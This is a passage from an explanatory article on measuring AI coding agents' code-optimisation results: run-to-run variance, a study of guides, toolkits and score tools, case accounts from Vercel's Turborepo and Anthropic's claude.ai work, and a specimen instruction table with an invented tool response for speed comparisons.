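Budanaz and colleagues test whether an aid helps by running the same agent with and without it. Accurate timing isn't enough for this comparison, because an agent can write very different programs on two attempts at the same task.

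Two models were each run 20 times on each of four kernels, with nothing changed between runs. On a text-searching kernel, one model's speedups ranged from 0.51× to almost 100×. Five of its 20 programs used the textbook algorithm and had a median speedup of 0.90×. Four others used a lookup table to handle several symbols at once and divided the work among threads, and their median speedup was 79×. Better timing could not remove this difference, because it came from the programs themselves.

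The smallest effect that a comparison can reliably detect is

smallest detectable ratio = exp(2.8 × √2 × σ / √*n*)

where *n* is the number of kernels and σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the speedup between identical runs. The factor 2.8 is the same one as in the calculation of how many timings an agent needs, and √2 appears because both setups vary. For the two models, σ was 0.41 and 1.09. With 40 kernels and one run of each setup per kernel, the smallest detectable effects are about 1.3× and 2.0×.

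An aid that made programs 10% faster would be valuable, but detecting that speedup would take about 290 kernels for the steadier model and 2,050 for the other. Both numbers are rough because the estimate of σ is based on only four kernels.

### What guides, toolkits and feedback changed

The researchers made 48 comparisons between pairs of setups, using three open-weight models. Speed differed significantly in 6 comparisons and was equivalent in 5, meaning that the data ruled out an effect as large as 1.2× in either direction. The other 37 were inconclusive.

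Combining comparisons of the same aid gives more precise results. In the table, a speed ratio above 1× means the change led to faster programs. Parentheses show 95% intervals.

| Change to the setup | Comparisons | Speed ratio | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a language guide | 20 | 1.05× (0.99–1.11) | No clear change |
| Add a performance toolkit | 7 | 0.96× (0.84–1.09) | 1.21× lower (1.08–1.36) |
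| Remove the score tool, loop kernels | 9 | 0.86× (0.78–0.95) | 1.42× lower (1.30–1.55) |
| Remove the score tool, scientific kernels | 3 | 0.81× (0.69–0.94) | 1.78× lower (1.49–2.12) |

The language guide covered the programming language, how to divide loops among threads, and general method. Its combined effect on speed was equivalent to no change, although two of the 20 comparisons showed significant gains of about 1.2×.

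The performance toolkit supplied profilers and instructions for using them. Agents solved about as many tasks with it as without it, and used about 17% fewer tokens when each reused input token is counted as a tenth of a token. The evidence on speed is inconclusive, with individual results ranging from 0.64× to 1.57×. The toolkit may help some models and languages and hinder others, but much of that range could be due to chance.

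These results show that advice that sounds useful may have no measurable effect, and that a toolkit can make an agent cheaper to run without clearly making its programs faster. But neither aid gave rules for timing code, so the results don't show whether the SUM agent's rule would help.

Removing the score tool had a clearer effect. The final programs were 14% slower on the loop kernels and 19% slower on the scientific ones, by the ratios in the table. The number of submissions doesn't explain this, since both groups could submit only once. In a separate comparison, allowing unlimited submissions instead of one didn't make programs faster.

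Better timing information is only one possible reason. The score tool also checks correctness, and agents without it solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the loop kernels. These agents also used fewer tokens, so they may have stopped earlier. Still, the results suggest that a judge is more useful when it gives feedback during the work than when it only grades the final program.

### Readable profiles and a quieter machine at Vercel

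In April 2026 the web-hosting company Vercel publicised its work on Turborepo, a tool that runs build and test tasks in large JavaScript projects. Anthony Shew, the engineer who led the work, described it in a company post. sysdesign-wiki's *Making Turborepo 96% faster with agents, sandboxes, and humans* (2026) summarises the post and quotes it at length.

Shew first asked eight agents to improve frequently used code and left them to work unattended. The prompt included the instruction "Make sure to add benches to check your work." Three agents produced usable changes.

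Some agents followed the instruction unhelpfully, by writing benchmarks for tiny parts of the program. A 97% improvement on one such benchmark made Turborepo only 0.02% faster in real use, so the part it measured must have taken up only about 0.02% of the running time. None of the agents ran Turborepo on its own source code to test a change, and none used its built-in profiler.

Shew then changed the format of the profiles. Turborepo normally writes them for an interactive viewer, with the details of each function spread over several lines. The new version is a text file that lists the slowest functions first, one per line, so an agent can search it easily. Shew reports "radically better optimization suggestions" from the same model, code and data, but this is a personal judgement, with no count of good and bad suggestions.

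Over the next four days, Shew and the agents produced more than 20 performance changes. Shew also reviewed the agents' plans before they edited any code and timed the whole program afterwards, so the results can't be attributed to the new format alone.

As Turborepo got faster, background programs on Shew's laptop made it hard to tell a 2% gain from a lucky run. Shew moved the tests to Vercel Sandbox, a temporary Linux environment that contains only what the user installs. A script copied the old and new programs into one sandbox, ran each twice as a warm-up, and then timed each 15 times. Vercel doesn't guarantee that a sandbox has its own hardware, so Shew advises against comparing results from different sandboxes.

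Even within one sandbox, the timing tool hyperfine normally finishes all runs of one program before starting the next, so if another workload on the same machine became busy halfway through, it could make one version look slower.

Vercel sells the sandbox, and sysdesign-wiki lists no figures comparing the sandbox's noise with the laptop's. Noise could hardly explain the overall improvement, though, because the time before Turborepo started its first task on Vercel's largest repository fell from 8.1 to 0.716 seconds. Low noise matters more for measuring the small changes made near the end.

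### Replacing the clock with counts at Anthropic

Anthropic's engineers gave their agent a different kind of tool. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026) describes how they used Claude to speed up the company's website and desktop app. They wanted Claude to test ideas overnight, without waiting for user data, and asked what it could measure instead of wall-clock time.

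For code that runs outside a browser, Claude proposed counting instructions under Valgrind, with the JavaScript engine set to behave predictably, so that one run could replace a series of noisy timings. Claude suggested other repeatable counts for code inside the browser, where instruction counts weren't available, such as how often an action makes the browser recalculate the page layout.

A lower count doesn't guarantee a faster page, so loading times on users' own devices are the results that matter. Thirteen measurements of common actions improved by an average factor of 3.1 between August 13 and 27. Each compared the 75th percentile, the time within which three quarters of the actions finished. The time until a user could type on a newly loaded page fell from 3.1 to 0.55 seconds.

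The users and their devices may have differed somewhat between the two dates, but that is unlikely to explain gains of this size. The account doesn't show how much the counts contributed, because the work also included about twenty projects the team had chosen in advance. Anthropic sells the agent product the team used.

### A specimen instruction and tool response

A prompt can be short if a tool carries out most of the procedure. The commands below are for an agent that can call a comparison tool but can't edit it.

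| Instruction to the agent | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Use the comparison tool for every speed claim. Don't write your own timing script. | Reading the wrong field or unit |
| Use the supplied workload, which represents real use. | Large gains on code that hardly affects users |
| Before the first edit, compare the original program with itself, then with a copy that is 2% slower. | Trusting a tool that reports false differences or misses real ones |
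| Write down the gain you expect before each comparison. | Explaining away an implausible result |
| Keep an edit only if the verdict is "faster". | Keeping an edit because of one fast run |
| Don't record an "inconclusive" edit as a failure. | Abandoning a useful idea whose effect is small |
| Compare the final program with the original in new runs, and report only that speedup. | Adding up gains that luck has inflated |

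The tool carries out the remaining steps and returns enough information for the agent to check the comparison. In this invented response, the edit may have a small effect.

| Tool response | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Programs: two different builds, both made from scratch with the same settings | Timing an old build or comparing compiler settings |
| Workload: 10 million records processed in every run | Testing a much smaller input by mistake |
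| Machine: same processor and boot identifier, no migration logged | Mistaking a faster machine for faster code |
| Output: correct in all 24 runs | Counting skipped work as a speedup |
| Runs: 12 pairs in random order, after a warm-up | Blaming or crediting the edit for a cold cache or a busy neighbour |
| Speedup: 1.008×, 95% interval 0.991× to 1.025× | Treating an uncertain estimate as exact |
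| Minimum worthwhile gain: 1.01×, set before the test | Lowering the standard to fit the result |
| Edits tested in this session: 17 | Forgetting that the best of many results is partly luck |
| **Verdict: inconclusive** | Treating weak evidence as proof that the edit works or doesn't |
| Next step: set the edit aside, or run 60 new pairs and use only those | Adding runs until the result looks good |

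The tool reports "faster" if the whole interval is above 1.01× and "no worthwhile gain" if the whole interval is below it. Here the interval spans 1.01×, so neither result applies. A tool that could only accept or reject would have to reject this edit, and the agent might conclude that the idea doesn't work.

The suggested number of new pairs is based on the noise in the 12 pairs, whose speedups have a standard deviation of about 2.7%. If the true gain is 2%, which is one percentage point above the minimum, confirming that it exceeds the minimum takes about 7.84 × (2.7/1)² ≈ 57 pairs. For a program that runs for 10 seconds, 60 pairs take 20 minutes, so an agent with many untested ideas may do better to set this edit aside.
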